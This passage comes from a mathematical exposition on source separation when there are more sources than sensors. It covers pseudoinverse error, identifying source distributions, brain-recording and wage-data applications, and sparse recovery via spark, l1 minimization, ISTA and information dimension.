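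### What the recordings still determine

The recordings and A still determine some weighted sums of the sources, c·s = c₁s₁ + … + c_N s_N. Moving s along the null space changes this sum unless c is perpendicular to every null vector. If c is perpendicular to all of them, it is a linear combination of the rows of A, and the same combination of the recordings gives the sum exactly.

In the running example, the condition is c₁ + c₂ = c₃. It holds for s₁ + s₃ and s₂ + s₃, which are the recordings themselves, and for s₁ − s₂, which equals x₁ − x₂. So we know the difference between the first two voices at every moment, but not the value of either one. The condition fails for s₁ + s₂ + s₃, so we do not know the total.

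No single voice can be recovered exactly either. A source s_j is exactly recoverable when every null vector of the mixing matrix has a zero in position j, which happens when its column a_j lies outside the span of the other columns. With two microphones and three or more columns, no two of them collinear, any two columns span the plane, so no source meets this condition.

With more microphones, some sources may qualify although the model as a whole is not separable. Suppose a fourth speaker has the column (1,1,1), and a third microphone picks up nobody else:

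x₁ = s₁ + s₃ + s₄
x₂ = s₂ + s₃ + s₄
x₃ = s₄.

The third recording gives s₄ exactly. Subtracting s₄ from the other two recordings gives the running example again, with the same line of solutions for the remaining three voices.

### What the best linear estimate loses

If exact recovery fails, how close can we get? Suppose that the sources are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, and that the rows of A are linearly independent. We want the N×M matrix W that minimizes the expected squared length of the error s − Wx. For the best W, the error is uncorrelated with x, since otherwise we could reduce it by adding some multiple of the recordings to the estimate. So

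0 = E[(s − Wx)xᵀ] = Aᵀ − WAAᵀ,

which gives W = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. This is the pseudoinverse of A, and Hyvärinen and Oja's textbook presents it as the simplest way to estimate the sources when A is known. In the running example, the estimates are

ŝ₁ = (2x₁ − x₂)/3
ŝ₂ = (2x₂ − x₁)/3
ŝ₃ = (x₁ + x₂)/3.

For x = (1,1), the estimated sources are (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), the point on the line of solutions closest to the origin. If the true sources are (1,1,0), this estimate assigns most of the sound to the third voice, which is silent.

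To find the average error, substitute x = As. The error is then (I − R)s with R = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A. The matrix R is symmetric and R² = R, so it is an orthogonal projection, and its trace is M. The expected squared length of the error is therefore

trace(I − R) = N − M.

Without any recordings, the best guess is zero for every source, with a total squared error of N. Each sensor reduces this error by one. The average loss per source is therefore 1 − M/N of its variance, which is one third in the running example. With twenty voices and two microphones, the loss is 90%, even though the distribution of the recordings determines all twenty columns of the mixing matrix if no voice is Gaussian.

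The losses add up to one regardless of A, but their division among the sources depends on A and can change if the microphones are moved. Suppose the third voice is three times as loud, so that a₃ = (3,3). The null space now consists of the multiples of (3,3,−1), and the losses are proportional to the squares of these entries, which gives 9/19 for each of the first two voices and 1/19 for the third. The loud voice is recovered almost intact, and most of the loss falls on the quieter ones.

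For Gaussian sources, no nonlinear estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the best linear estimate. For other sources, estimates based on the posterior distribution of the sources s given the observations x can do better.

### Gaussian background in brain recordings

Brain recordings are a practical case in which ICA estimates the mixing matrix columns of some sources correctly but not the values of those sources. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electric field at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures its magnetic field. Researchers often analyze both with ordinary ICA, which assumes as many sources as sensors, although the brain very likely has more.

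Grosse-Wentrup and Buss (2007), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via Linearly Constrained Minimum Variance Spatial Filtering*, asked what ordinary ICA finds when N is greater than M but only L sources, fewer than M, are non-Gaussian. The algorithm looks for an invertible M×M matrix W that makes the outputs y = Wx independent. If it succeeds, each non-Gaussian source appears in only one output, by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If s_j appears only in output i, then Wa_j is nonzero only in position i, so a_j is a multiple of the ith column of W⁻¹. The columns of W⁻¹ therefore include the mixing columns of all non-Gaussian sources, up to scale. The Gaussian sources can appear in every output.

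The two-source model we found earlier for the running example, where s₁ and s₂ are Gaussian and s₃ is not, is a solution of this kind. Its column (1,1) correctly equals a₃. But the corresponding output, (x₁ + x₂)/2 = s₃ + (s₁ + s₂)/2, is the third voice plus a Gaussian background, which has variance ½ if s₁ and s₂ have variance one.

This works only because there are few non-Gaussian sources. If more than M sources are non-Gaussian, no W makes the outputs independent, because two of those sources would have to share a column of W⁻¹, which would make their own columns collinear. Grosse-Wentrup (2008), in *Feature Extraction in Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, concludes that ordinary ICA then recovers neither the columns nor the sources. The distribution of x may still determine the columns, but finding them requires a different method.

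To reduce the background, Grosse-Wentrup and Buss pass the recordings through a second filter. They choose the vector v that minimizes the variance of v·x subject to v·a_j = 1, so that s_j keeps its full strength while as little as possible of everything else gets through. If C is the covariance matrix of x, the solution is

v = C⁻¹a_j / (a_jᵀC⁻¹a_j).

In the example with one non-Gaussian voice, v = (½,½). This is the filter that ICA already found, and the background still has variance ½.

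The two filters agree whenever the ICA outputs are exactly uncorrelated. In that case WCWᵀ is a diagonal matrix D, so C⁻¹ = WᵀD⁻¹W, and C⁻¹a_j is a multiple of the ith row of W. The second filter can therefore help only if some outputs remain correlated. This is likely in practice, because with two or more non-Gaussian sources, exactly independent outputs exist only if the background covariance has a special form.

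In Grosse-Wentrup's tests, the combination reconstructed MEG responses to sounds significantly better than ordinary ICA did, but it brought no improvement on EEG recordings of people imagining movements. Grosse-Wentrup attributes the difference to what each analysis measures. The MEG analysis measures the time course of the response, which the background corrupts. The EEG analysis measures only changes in a source's variance, and a steady Gaussian background doesn't affect these because it adds the same amount to the variance throughout.

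### Noise in a square mixture

Sensor noise causes the same problem even when there are as many microphones as voices. Let x = As + e, where A is square, invertible and known, and e is noise. Inverting A gives

A⁻¹x = s + A⁻¹e,

which is s plus a transformed version of the noise. If the noise at each microphone is independent with variance σ², we can count it as M extra sources. The mixture then has 2M sources and the M×2M matrix (A, σI), and every change in s can hide behind an opposite change in the noise.

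The pseudoinverse formula applies to this larger matrix too. For unit-variance voices, its rows give the estimate

ŝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹x.

Koldovský and Tichavský, in *Methods of Fair Comparison of Performance of Linear ICA Techniques*, recommend this estimate, rather than A⁻¹x, as the standard for judging algorithms on noisy data. The difference is large when the columns of A are nearly collinear. For example, if the columns are (1,0) and (1,0.1) and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, inverting A gives 10x₂ as the estimate of s₂. This multiplies the noise by ten, making it as strong as the voice. The mean squared error is then 1, no better than always guessing zero. The recommended estimate reduces it to about one third.

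In a simulation with binary signals, Koldovský and Tichavský found that two common ICA algorithms, FastICA and JADE, made fewer bit errors than applying the inverse of the true mixing matrix to the data, which gives A⁻¹x. The algorithms had only the noisy data, but their outputs were closer to the best linear estimate of the sources than to A⁻¹x. How well an algorithm recovers A is therefore a poor measure of how well it recovers the sources, s.

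Koldovský and Tichavský also point out that the data do not determine the noise level σ. We can still compute the best linear estimate without knowing σ, because the matrix AAᵀ + σ²I that it requires is the covariance matrix of x, which we can estimate directly. *A Pseudo-Euclidean Iteration for Optimal Recovery in Noisy ICA* (2015) shows that, up to the scale of each output, the best unmixing matrix is the same however we divide the data into sources and Gaussian noise, even with more sources than sensors. But the size of the estimate's error remains unknown, because it depends on how much of the Gaussian variation belongs to the source and how much to the noise.

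## Can the distribution of each source be recovered?

A single observation in the running example leaves a line of possible source values. Together, the observations contain more information because they show how often each pair (x₁, x₂) occurs, which depends on the sources' distributions. The model is unique in Eriksson and Koivunen's sense if the data determine both the mixing matrix A and the distribution of every source. No overcomplete model is separable, but Eriksson writes that uniqueness "essentially means separability for overcomplete mixtures".

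Economists study the same equation, x = As, as a factor model, usually with a matrix they know in advance. In *Recovering Latent Variables by Matching*, Arellano and Bonhomme (2019) explain that when N > M, we cannot identify the values of the hidden variables, but we can identify their distributions under suitable conditions.

### Three distributions from two recordings

Suppose we know A in the running example. Its second characteristic function is

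ψ_x(u₁, u₂) = ψ₁(u₁) + ψ₂(u₂) + ψ₃(u₁ + u₂).

Only the last term depends on both u₁ and u₂, so differentiating once with respect to each removes the other two:

∂²ψ_x/∂u₁∂u₂ = ψ₃″(u₁ + u₂).

The left-hand side depends only on the distribution of x, so we now know ψ₃″(t) for every t. Differentiating twice with respect to u₁ instead gives ψ₁″(u₁) + ψ₃″(u₁ + u₂), from which we can subtract ψ₃″. The same works for u₂, and so

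ψ₁″(t) = ∂²ψ_x/∂u₁² (t, 0) − ψ₃″(t)
ψ₂″(t) = ∂²ψ_x/∂u₂² (0, t) − ψ₃″(t).

To recover ψ_j, we integrate twice, which requires two constants. The first is ψ_j(0) = log 1 = 0. The second is ψ_j′(0) = iE[s_j], which depends on the mean of the source. The recordings do not determine the means of the sources, so we set them by convention, for instance to zero. We then know all three functions, which determine the three distributions.

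At t = 0, ψ″ is minus the variance, so the calculation reduces to ordinary variances and covariances. The covariance of the two recordings is the variance of s₃, and subtracting it from the variance of x₁ gives the variance of s₁. Higher moments work similarly. If the sources have mean zero, then E[x₁²x₂] = E[s₃³], so we can tell from the recordings whether the third voice has a skewed distribution. Arellano and Bonhomme credit the general result for this matrix to a 1967 paper by Kotlarski, who treated x₁ and x₂ as two measurements of the same quantity s₃, with errors s₁ and s₂.

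The calculation assumes that we know A and that the sources are independent. It also assumes that the sources have finite variances, so that the second derivatives exist, and that no φ_j(t) = exp(ψ_j(t)) is ever zero, so that the logarithm exists for every t. We can drop the finite-variance assumption by using differences instead of derivatives, as in the proof of identifiability.

If we know A, we can recover the source distributions even when the sources are Gaussian. For example, if all three have variance one, the mixed derivative is −1, and the calculation correctly returns three variances of one. But the two-source mixture found earlier produces the same data, so this answer depends on already knowing A, which we can find from the data only if the sources are non-Gaussian.

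We can also use the equations to check the model, because the mixed derivative must have the same value at every point where u₁ + u₂ = t, including (t, 0) and (0, t). If it doesn't, the matrix is wrong or the sources are not independent.

### Products of weights

For a general matrix with entries a_lj, differentiating with respect to u_l and u_m gives

∂²ψ_x/∂u_l∂u_m = Σ_j a_lj a_mj ψ_j″(a_j·u).

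At a fixed u, these are M(M+1)/2 linear equations in the N unknown numbers ψ_j″(a_j·u). The coefficients of the jth unknown form a column containing the products of pairs of entries of a_j. We can solve for the unknowns if these N columns are linearly independent. In the running example, the columns are (1,0,0), (0,0,1) and (1,1,1), with the products in the order 11, 12, 22, and they are independent.

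The method therefore allows at most M(M+1)/2 sources with M sensors, or three with two sensors and 55 with ten. Bonhomme and Robin (2006) turned the calculation into an estimator in *Generalized Nonparametric Deconvolution with an Application to Earnings Dynamics*. The same limit applies there and in the journal version, Bonhomme and Robin (2010).

Taking third derivatives raises the limit on the number of sources. The coefficients of ψ_j‴ are products of three entries of a_j, and M sensors give M(M+1)(M+2)/6 different products, or 220 for ten sensors. If the columns of these products are linearly independent, the data determine every ψ_j‴, which leaves only the mean and variance of each source undetermined. Székely and Rao proved in 2000 that if these two moments are known, ten mixtures can determine the distributions of up to 220 sources.

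Eriksson's uniqueness theorem also covers models in which the mixing matrix A is unknown. For overcomplete models, it assumes one condition on the sources and another on A. The table lists the theorem's main cases for sources whose characteristic functions are never zero. The numbers in it hold for almost all matrices of the given size.

| Sources | Products of entries that must be independent | Limit with 2 sensors | Limit with 10 sensors |
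|---|---|---|---|
| None is Gaussian | twofold | 3 | 55 |
| None has a Gaussian part | threefold | 4 | 220 |
| No φ_j has a polynomial factor | no condition | none | none |

A source has a Gaussian part if it is the sum of some variable and an independent Gaussian. "Polynomial factor" means a factor exp(P(t)) of φ_j, where P is a polynomial of degree 2 or more and dividing φ_j by this factor leaves a characteristic function. A Gaussian part is the case P(t) = −σ²t²/2. The theorem has further cases between the last two rows, with products of more entries and polynomials of higher degree.

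Eriksson also gives a version of the second row that allows the sources to have Gaussian parts if their variances are finite. The argument is to rescale every source to variance one and then apply Székely and Rao's theorem. This does not work because the theorem compares sources mixed by the same matrix, and two models of the same data can have different columns after the rescaling. The data determine the columns only up to scale, and rescaling a source also rescales its column. The next example meets all the conditions of this version, but its source distributions are not determined.

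### Same matrix, different sources

We add a fourth source with the column (1,−1) to the running example. Let z₁, …, z₄ be independent variables with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and let g₁ and g₂ be independent standard Gaussians. The following two models produce the same recordings.

| Column | Source in the first model | Source in the second model |
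|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | z₁ | z₁ + g₁ + g₂ |
| (0,1) | z₂ | z₂ + g₁ − g₂ |
| (1,1) | z₃ + g₁ | z₃ |
| (1,−1) | z₄ + g₂ | z₄ |

In both models, x₁ = z₁ + z₃ + z₄ + g₁ + g₂ and x₂ = z₂ + z₃ − z₄ + g₁ − g₂. The sources are independent and none is Gaussian, so the data determine all four columns of the mixing matrix. But the data do not determine whether the Gaussian noise belongs to the first two sources or the last two. The example comes from Eriksson and Koivunen's *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, which states it for complex-valued sources.

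This exchange is possible because the twofold products are linearly dependent: 2a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ = a₃a₃ᵀ + a₄a₄ᵀ. Any such dependence lets us move Gaussian parts between sources in the same way. According to Bonhomme and Robin, Székely and Rao proved that whenever the twofold products are linearly dependent, there are sources whose distributions the data do not determine. Knowing the source variances removes the ambiguity in the example, because moving the Gaussian parts changes those variances.

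Polynomials of higher degree can cancel too. Eriksson gives an example with two sensors and six sources, whose columns are (1,0), (0,1), (1,7), (1,−2), (1,3) and (1,6). It relies on the identity

2u₁³ − 108u₂³ + (u₁+7u₂)³ − (u₁−2u₂)³ − (u₁+3u₂)³ − (u₁+6u₂)³ = 0.

Two distributions can have second characteristic functions that differ by exactly it³. Multiplying a variable by k multiplies this difference by k³. So we can give all six sources the first distribution or all six the second, each scaled to match its coefficient in the identity, and the differences cancel in ψ_x. If the two distributions have third moments, they differ in their third cumulant, which measures asymmetry, so the data don't determine the skewness of the sources. This requires rather special distributions, and Gaussian parts are a more realistic problem because a source can easily include some Gaussian noise of its own.

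A different failure occurs when characteristic functions are zero on whole intervals. Eriksson adapts an example of Székely and Rao's that uses the matrix of the running example. Let φ₁(t) = φ₂(t) = 1 − |t| for |t| ≤ 1 and zero elsewhere, and let φ₃(t) = 1 − |t|/2 for |t| ≤ 2 and zero elsewhere. The characteristic function of the recordings is

φ_x(u₁, u₂) = φ₁(u₁)φ₂(u₂)φ₃(u₁ + u₂).

The first two factors are both nonzero only if u₁ and u₂ lie between −1 and 1, and then u₁ + u₂ lies between −2 and 2. The values of φ₃ outside that interval therefore do not affect the product. We can replace φ₃ with the function that repeats its triangle with period 4, which is also a characteristic function, without changing the distribution of the recordings.

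The original third source has density sin²(s)/(πs²), so s₃ is exactly zero with probability zero. The replacement takes only the values 0 and odd multiples of π/2, and it is 0 with probability ½. We therefore cannot tell from any number of recordings whether the third speaker is silent half of the time or never. The columns of A are still determined, because the proof of identifiability uses φ_x only near u = 0, where the two versions agree. To recover a distribution, we generally need its characteristic function on the whole line.

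Isolated zeros usually don't prevent recovery. The characteristic function of a uniform source has infinitely many, but like that of any bounded source it is analytic, so its values near the origin determine it everywhere. In the hexagon example, the recordings therefore determine the distributions of the three uniform voices, up to location. Evdokimov and White relaxed the condition on zeros in 2012, as Arellano and Bonhomme note in a 2020 revision of their paper.

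### Estimating the distributions

Bonhomme and Robin base their estimator on the derivative calculation. They replace the expectations in the second derivatives of ψ_x with sample averages, solve the linear equations, integrate twice, and convert each characteristic function into a density. The conversion is an integral over all t, which they cut off at a finite value because the estimates become unreliable for large t.

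This happens quickly in the running example when all three sources are standard Gaussians. To estimate φ₃(3), we can use any u with u₁ + u₂ = 3. Bonhomme and Robin recommend the shortest, (1.5, 1.5), where φ_x is e^(−6.75), or about 0.0012. An average over n observations has an error of roughly 1/√n, so it takes about 730,000 observations to reduce the error to the size of φ_x itself. At (0, 3), the direction that an earlier estimator used, φ_x is only about a ninth as large. Density estimates therefore converge more slowly than the usual 1/√n. The smoother the distributions of the other sources, the slower the convergence, and if those sources are Gaussian, the error may shrink only like a power of 1/log n.

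Bonhomme and Robin applied the method to the wages of 659 American men between 1978 and 1987. They model each year's change in log wages, after adjusting for education, age and similar variables, as

x_t = p_t + r_t − r_{t−1},

where p_t is a permanent shock, such as a promotion, and r_t is a transitory one, such as a bonus, which raises the wage in one year and drops out in the next. The model itself supplies the matrix, with entries 0, 1 and −1. After merging collinear columns, there are nine recordings and 17 sources.

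Bonhomme and Robin estimate that permanent shocks account for 26% of the variance of yearly wage changes. Both kinds of shock have a sharper peak and fatter tails than a Gaussian. The estimated densities reproduce the middle of the wage data well but miss the tails. They imply that yearly wage changes have a variance of 0.058 and a kurtosis of 6.5, but the values in the data are 0.092 and 24. In simulations, too, the method did worst with strongly skewed or heavy-tailed sources. Bonhomme and Robin point out that skewness and peakedness, which are needed to estimate A from higher moments, make the source distributions harder to estimate.

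Arellano and Bonhomme avoid characteristic functions. They first guess n values for each source, combine these values at random, and mix them with the known A to get n artificial observations. Then they pair each artificial observation with a real one to minimize the total squared distance, adjust the guessed values to reduce the distance further, and repeat. The final values estimate the distribution of each source. No value corresponds to a particular observation, because the sources were combined at random.

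They tested this on the matrix of the running example with only 100 observations. For Gaussian sources, the integrated squared error of the estimated density of s₃, averaged over 100 simulations, was 0.004, compared with 0.012 for Bonhomme and Robin's estimator. For log-normal sources, which are strongly skewed, it was 0.054 compared with 0.334. Both methods were given the true matrix A, so these figures do not include any error from estimating it.

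### Averages over the sources

Once we know the sources' distributions and have fixed their locations, we can calculate the average E[g(s)] for any function g for which it exists, because independence makes the joint density the product of the individual densities. For example, we can calculate how often the third voice exceeds some level or is louder than the first.

Some questions can be answered from the distributions of the sources alone. Arellano and Bonhomme studied how the risk to household incomes changes over the business cycle, using American survey data from 1969 to 1992 and a similar model of permanent and transitory shocks. They did not need to know which shock each household received. They found no clear relation between economic growth and the spread of permanent shocks (coefficient −0.25, standard error 0.30). The skewness of those shocks did rise with growth (coefficient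 3.08, standard error 0.76). An additional percentage point of growth went with an increase of about 0.03 in a skewness index that runs from −1 to 1.

Knowing the distributions of the sources does not necessarily determine which s produced a particular x, although the distributions can serve as a prior for guessing it. Suppose each voice in the running example is either silent, with value 0, or speaking, with value 1, each with probability ½. The observation (1,1) could come from either (1,1,0) or (0,0,1), and both of these source values have probability ⅛. Among 8,000 observations, we expect about 2,000 to be (1,1), and about 1,000 of those to come from the third voice alone. We cannot tell from the data which ones did, because all 2,000 are identical.

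## Which restrictions on the sources make exact recovery possible?

When every voice in the running example is either silent (0) or speaking (1), the observation (1,1) is ambiguous only because the third column of A is exactly the sum of the first two. If the third speaker moves a little, so that a₃ becomes (0.6, 0.7), this coincidence disappears:

| Voices speaking | x with a₃ = (1,1) | x with a₃ = (0.6, 0.7) |
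|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| first | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| second | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| third | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.7) |
| first and second | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| first and third | (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.7) |
| second and third | (1, 2) | (0.6, 1.7) |
| all three | (2, 2) | (1.6, 1.7) |

All eight observations in the last column are different, so anyone who knows the new matrix can recover the three sources from the two recordings, even though N is still greater than M.

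The new matrix also has a null space, the multiples of (0.6, 0.7, −1), so every observation still fits a whole line of source vectors. But each line contains at most one binary vector, because two binary vectors on the same line would differ by 1 in s₃ and therefore by 0.6 in s₁, and binary values can't differ by 0.6.

The same reasoning works for any set S of values that the source vector can take. Two vectors s and s′ in S produce the same observation exactly when A(s − s′) = 0. So x determines s if and only if the null space of A contains no difference between two distinct members of S. We can work out the size of the null space from the number of dimensions, but not whether it contains such a difference.

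If the sources are binary, the difference between any two source vectors has entries −1, 0 or 1. When the first two columns of the mixing matrix are (1,0) and (0,1), two different source vectors can produce the same mixture only if both entries of the third column, a₃, are also −1, 0 or 1. Only nine points in the plane meet this condition, so almost any third column allows exact recovery.

If every source is either 0 or 1, even one sensor can be enough. For example, if x = s₁ + 2s₂ + 4s₃, then x is a number from 0 to 7 whose binary digits are the three sources. Independence alone would not reveal the weights 1, 2 and 4, but someone who knows them can recover every source. Adding sources in this way requires more precise measurement. Twenty sources would need weights up to 524,288, and the source with weight 1 would be lost unless x were measured to about one part in a million.

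### Sparse sources

Most signals vary continuously, so we need a restriction that leaves the amplitudes free. A common one is sparsity, which means that most sources are zero at any given moment. A source vector is K-sparse if at most K of its entries are nonzero.

The relevant property of the mixing matrix A is its spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. Every K-sparse vector s can be recovered from As if and only if the spark is greater than 2K. Georgiev and Cichocki, in *Sparseness Theorems and Sparse Representation of Signals*, credit the sufficiency of this condition to David Donoho and Michael Elad. If s and s′ are both K-sparse and As = As′, then s − s′ is a null vector with at most 2K nonzero entries. If it were nonzero, at most 2K columns would be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2K, so s = s′. Conversely, if the spark is at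 most 2K, some nonzero null vector n has at most 2K nonzero entries. Splitting these entries into two groups of at most K gives n = s − s′, where s and s′ are different K-sparse vectors with As = As′.

In the running example, any two columns are linearly independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the theorem allows K = 1. When only one voice speaks at a time, the observation is a multiple of (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1), and we can recover who is speaking from its direction and how loudly from its length. Recovery fails with K = 2 because the null vector (1,1,−1) splits into (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), the familiar pair of source vectors that produce the same observation.

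Any M + 1 vectors in M dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most M + 1. Guaranteeing exact recovery of every K-sparse vector therefore requires at least 2K sensors. Georgiev and Cichocki note that almost all matrices have the maximum spark of M + 1.

### Every source vector or almost every one

We can allow more active sources if we accept exceptions that have probability zero. For example, suppose three microphones record four voices, and the mixing matrix has columns (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (1,1,1). Its spark is 4, so the theorem guarantees recovery only for K = 1. If two voices speak at a time, with amplitudes from a continuous distribution, every observation x lies on one of six planes, each spanned by a pair of columns. Any two of these planes meet only in a line, and x falls on such a line with probability zero. So x almost always lies on a single plane, which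 identifies the two active voices. Since their columns are linearly independent, x then determines their amplitudes.

There are exceptions, such as the source vectors (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,−1,1), which both produce (1,1,0). But this ambiguity arises only when s₁ and s₂ are exactly equal. For example, no other source vector with at most two nonzero entries produces the same mixture as (1, 0.8, 0, 0). If the amplitudes were always 1 or −1 with equal probability, s₁ and s₂ would be equal half of the time when both are active, so the exceptions would no longer be negligible.

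Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki (2004), in *Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform*, state the general result that if every M×M submatrix of A is invertible and fewer than M sources are active, x determines s except on a set of measure zero. This holds because, as with the six planes, two different sets of K columns span different K-dimensional subspaces when K is less than M; otherwise K + 1 columns would be dependent. These subspaces overlap only in a set of lower dimension.

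Exact recovery fails once K reaches M, because any M columns form a basis and can be combined to produce any observation. In the running example, the source vectors (3,1,0), (2,0,1) and (0,−2,3) each have two active voices, and all produce x = (3,1).

With two sensors, both results allow only one active source. With 100 sensors and a generic matrix, we can recover every source vector with up to 50 active sources and almost every source vector with up to 99.

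Independent sources never satisfy a strict limit on K. If each voice in the running example is active with probability 0.1, independently of the others, at most one voice is active in 97.2% of observations, and we can recover all three sources from those. In the other 2.8%, two or three voices overlap and recovery fails. We can tell these cases apart because, with continuous amplitudes, an observation with overlapping voices almost never falls on one of the three lines.

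### ℓ1 minimization

Uniqueness does not tell us how to find the solution. The obvious method is to try every set of K columns, but with N = 100 and K = 10 there are about 17 trillion sets. A common alternative is ℓ1 minimization, which looks for the solution with the smallest total amplitude:

minimize |s₁| + … + |s_N| subject to As = x.

The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is also the most probable one if the sources have a Laplace prior. In *Analysis of Sparse Representation and Blind Source Separation*, Li, Cichocki and Amari (2004) write s as the difference of two nonnegative vectors, which turns the problem into a linear program that fast standard algorithms can solve. They prove that for almost every matrix the solution is unique and has at most M nonzero entries.

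In the running example we can solve the problem by hand. On the line of solutions, the total is

|x₁ − t| + |x₂ − t| + |t|,

the sum of the distances from t to the three numbers x₁, x₂ and 0. The median of the three numbers minimizes this sum. For x = (1,1), the median is 1, so ℓ1 minimization returns (0,0,1), with a total of 1. The other binary explanation, (1,1,0), has a total of 2. The pseudoinverse estimate (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), which minimizes the sum of squares instead, has a total of 4/3. If only one voice is active, the median formula always recovers it exactly. If the first two voices really were speaking, the answer (0,0,1) is wrong.

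The result of ℓ1 minimization depends on the lengths of the columns, which the data do not determine. If we describe the third voice by the column (0.4, 0.4), its amplitude must be 2.5 to produce (1,1), so ℓ1 minimization now chooses (1,1,0), whose total amplitude is only 2. Li and colleagues therefore give all columns unit length. Then ℓ1 minimization always recovers the sources exactly when only one is active, because the triangle inequality keeps the total amplitude from being less than the length of x, and only the column collinear with x, used alone, reaches this minimum.

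Donoho and Elad proved that when more than one source is active, ℓ1 minimization still finds the sparsest solution if the number of active sources, K, is less than (1 + 1/μ)/2. Here μ is the coherence, the largest absolute inner product between two unit-length columns of the mixing matrix. This condition is often far stricter than necessary. For a random matrix with 10 sensors and 15 sources, it typically guarantees only K = 1, but in Li and colleagues' simulations ℓ1 minimization found the sparsest solution more than 97% of the time with K = 5.

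ℓ1 minimization can also fail within the limit set by the spark. Georgiev and Cichocki used a random 5×12 matrix to mix twelve sources, only two of which were active, with amplitudes 2 and −3. The true solution has a total absolute amplitude of 5, but ℓ1 minimization returned five active sources with a total of about 3.4. Their remedy is to solve the problem repeatedly, each time leaving one or a few sources out of the sum being minimized. They can stop as soon as a solution has at most M/2 nonzero entries, because the spark theorem then guarantees that no other solution is as sparse.

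### ISTA

In practice, the observations contain noise and As need not equal x exactly. The usual problem is then to minimize

½‖x − As‖² + λ(|s₁| + … + |s_N|),

where λ sets the price of amplitude relative to the reconstruction error. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from s = 0 and repeats two operations. It first moves s in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, replacing s with s + ηAᵀ(x − As). Then it moves every entry toward zero by ηλ, and any entry that would cross zero becomes zero. The step size η must be small enough, and the inverse of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA is a safe choice.

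In the running example that eigenvalue is 3, so let η = 1/3, and let λ = 0.1. For x = (1,1), the first round gives (0.30, 0.30, 0.63), close to the pseudoinverse estimate. Each further round lowers s₁ and s₂ by about 0.011 and raises s₃ by the same amount. After 28 rounds in total, s₁ and s₂ are exactly zero, and s₃ then converges to 0.95. The penalty λ causes the 5% shortfall, which shrinks as λ does.

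FISTA, which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, applies the same round to a point extrapolated from the last two results and usually converges much faster. Both algorithms solve a new optimization problem for each observation, unlike an encoder that computes s in one pass.

### How many sensors does ℓ1 minimization need?

The spark is hard to compute, and it does not tell us whether two sparse vectors produce clearly different observations or almost identical ones. The restricted isometry property measures this. A matrix has the property of order 2K with constant δ if

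(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²

for every 2K-sparse vector s. Any δ below 1 implies that no nonzero 2K-sparse vector is in the null space, so the spark is greater than 2K. If δ is small enough, ℓ1 minimization recovers every K-sparse vector. With all columns scaled to unit length, the running example has δ = 1/√2, or about 0.71, for K = 1.

Random Gaussian matrices have the property with high probability if M is at least C·K·log(N/K) for some constant C. The required number of sensors therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of active sources and only logarithmically with the total number. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a million sources with 100 active at a time, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 sensors and approximate recovery by a linear map needs about 20,000. Both figures assume that the unknown constants equal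 one, so they show only the scale of the difference.

### Information dimension

Even the best method has a limit, which depends on how much of each source is continuous. Wu and Verdú, in *Rényi information dimension* (2010), express this limit through a quantity that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1959. Round a source down to a multiple of 1/m and let H_m be the entropy of the rounded value. The information dimension is

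d = lim H_m / log m as m → ∞.

If a source is uniform between 0 and 1, its rounded value has m equally likely outcomes and entropy log m, so d = 1. The rounded value of a binary source has entropy at most log 2 however fine the rounding, so d = 0. If a source is zero with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise uniform, the entropy of its rounded value is approximately ρ log m plus a constant, so d = ρ.

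Suppose that all N sources follow the same known distribution, independently of one another, and that A is known. The distribution may combine a discrete part with a part that has a density, and its tails must not be extremely heavy; a finite mean is more than enough. Let ρ be the probability of the continuous part. As N grows, exact recovery has these limits:

- If M/N stays above ρ, almost every matrix allows recovery with an error probability that tends to zero.
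- If M/N stays below ρ, the error probability tends to one for every matrix and every recovery method.

For sparse sources, this agrees with the condition that K be less than M, because about ρN sources are active at any moment. With 1,000 sources, 130 sensors and ρ = 0.1, the number of active sources has mean 100 and standard deviation 9.5, so it reaches M in only about one of every 1,000 observations. Purely discrete sources have a threshold of zero, which is consistent with the example of recovering three binary voices from a single sensor. For fully continuous sources, the threshold is M/N = 1, so no overcomplete mixture allows exact recovery, whatever the shape of the distribution.

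Wu and Verdú's theorem does not address computing time. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2011) compares the threshold with what ℓ1 minimization achieves. At ρ = 0.1, ℓ1 minimization needs M/N of about 0.33, or 3.3 times the optimum, and the ratio grows without limit as ρ shrinks. For the million sources with 100 active, their formula for ℓ1 minimization gives about 1,300 sensors, while the theoretical optimum is only slightly more than 100. The 920 sensors would therefore be too few for ℓ1 minimization.

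The gap can be even larger for nearly discrete sources. Suppose each source is 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that with probability ρ it takes some value in between. The optimal M/N is again ρ, but recovery by a linear program that only constrains each entry to lie between 0 and 1 requires M/N of at least (1 + ρ)/2. The constraint doesn't reflect that most values are exactly 0 or 1, so the method needs at least half as many sensors as sources.

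### What noise changes

Discrete sources can still be recovered exactly when the noise is small enough. With a₃ = (0.6, 0.7), the two closest observations in the table, (0.6, 0.7) and (1, 1), are 0.5 apart. As long as the noise moves x by less than 0.25, choosing the nearest of the eight points gives the correct source values.

Continuous amplitudes are never exactly recoverable from noisy data. The question is whether a small amount of noise causes only a small error, and looking for the sparsest exact solution fails this test. Suppose only the third voice is active, with s₃ = 1, and noise changes the observation from (1,1) to (1.02, 0.99). No single voice can produce this observation. Three solutions with two active voices can:

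(0.03, 0, 0.99), (0, −0.03, 1.02) and (1.02, 0.99, 0).

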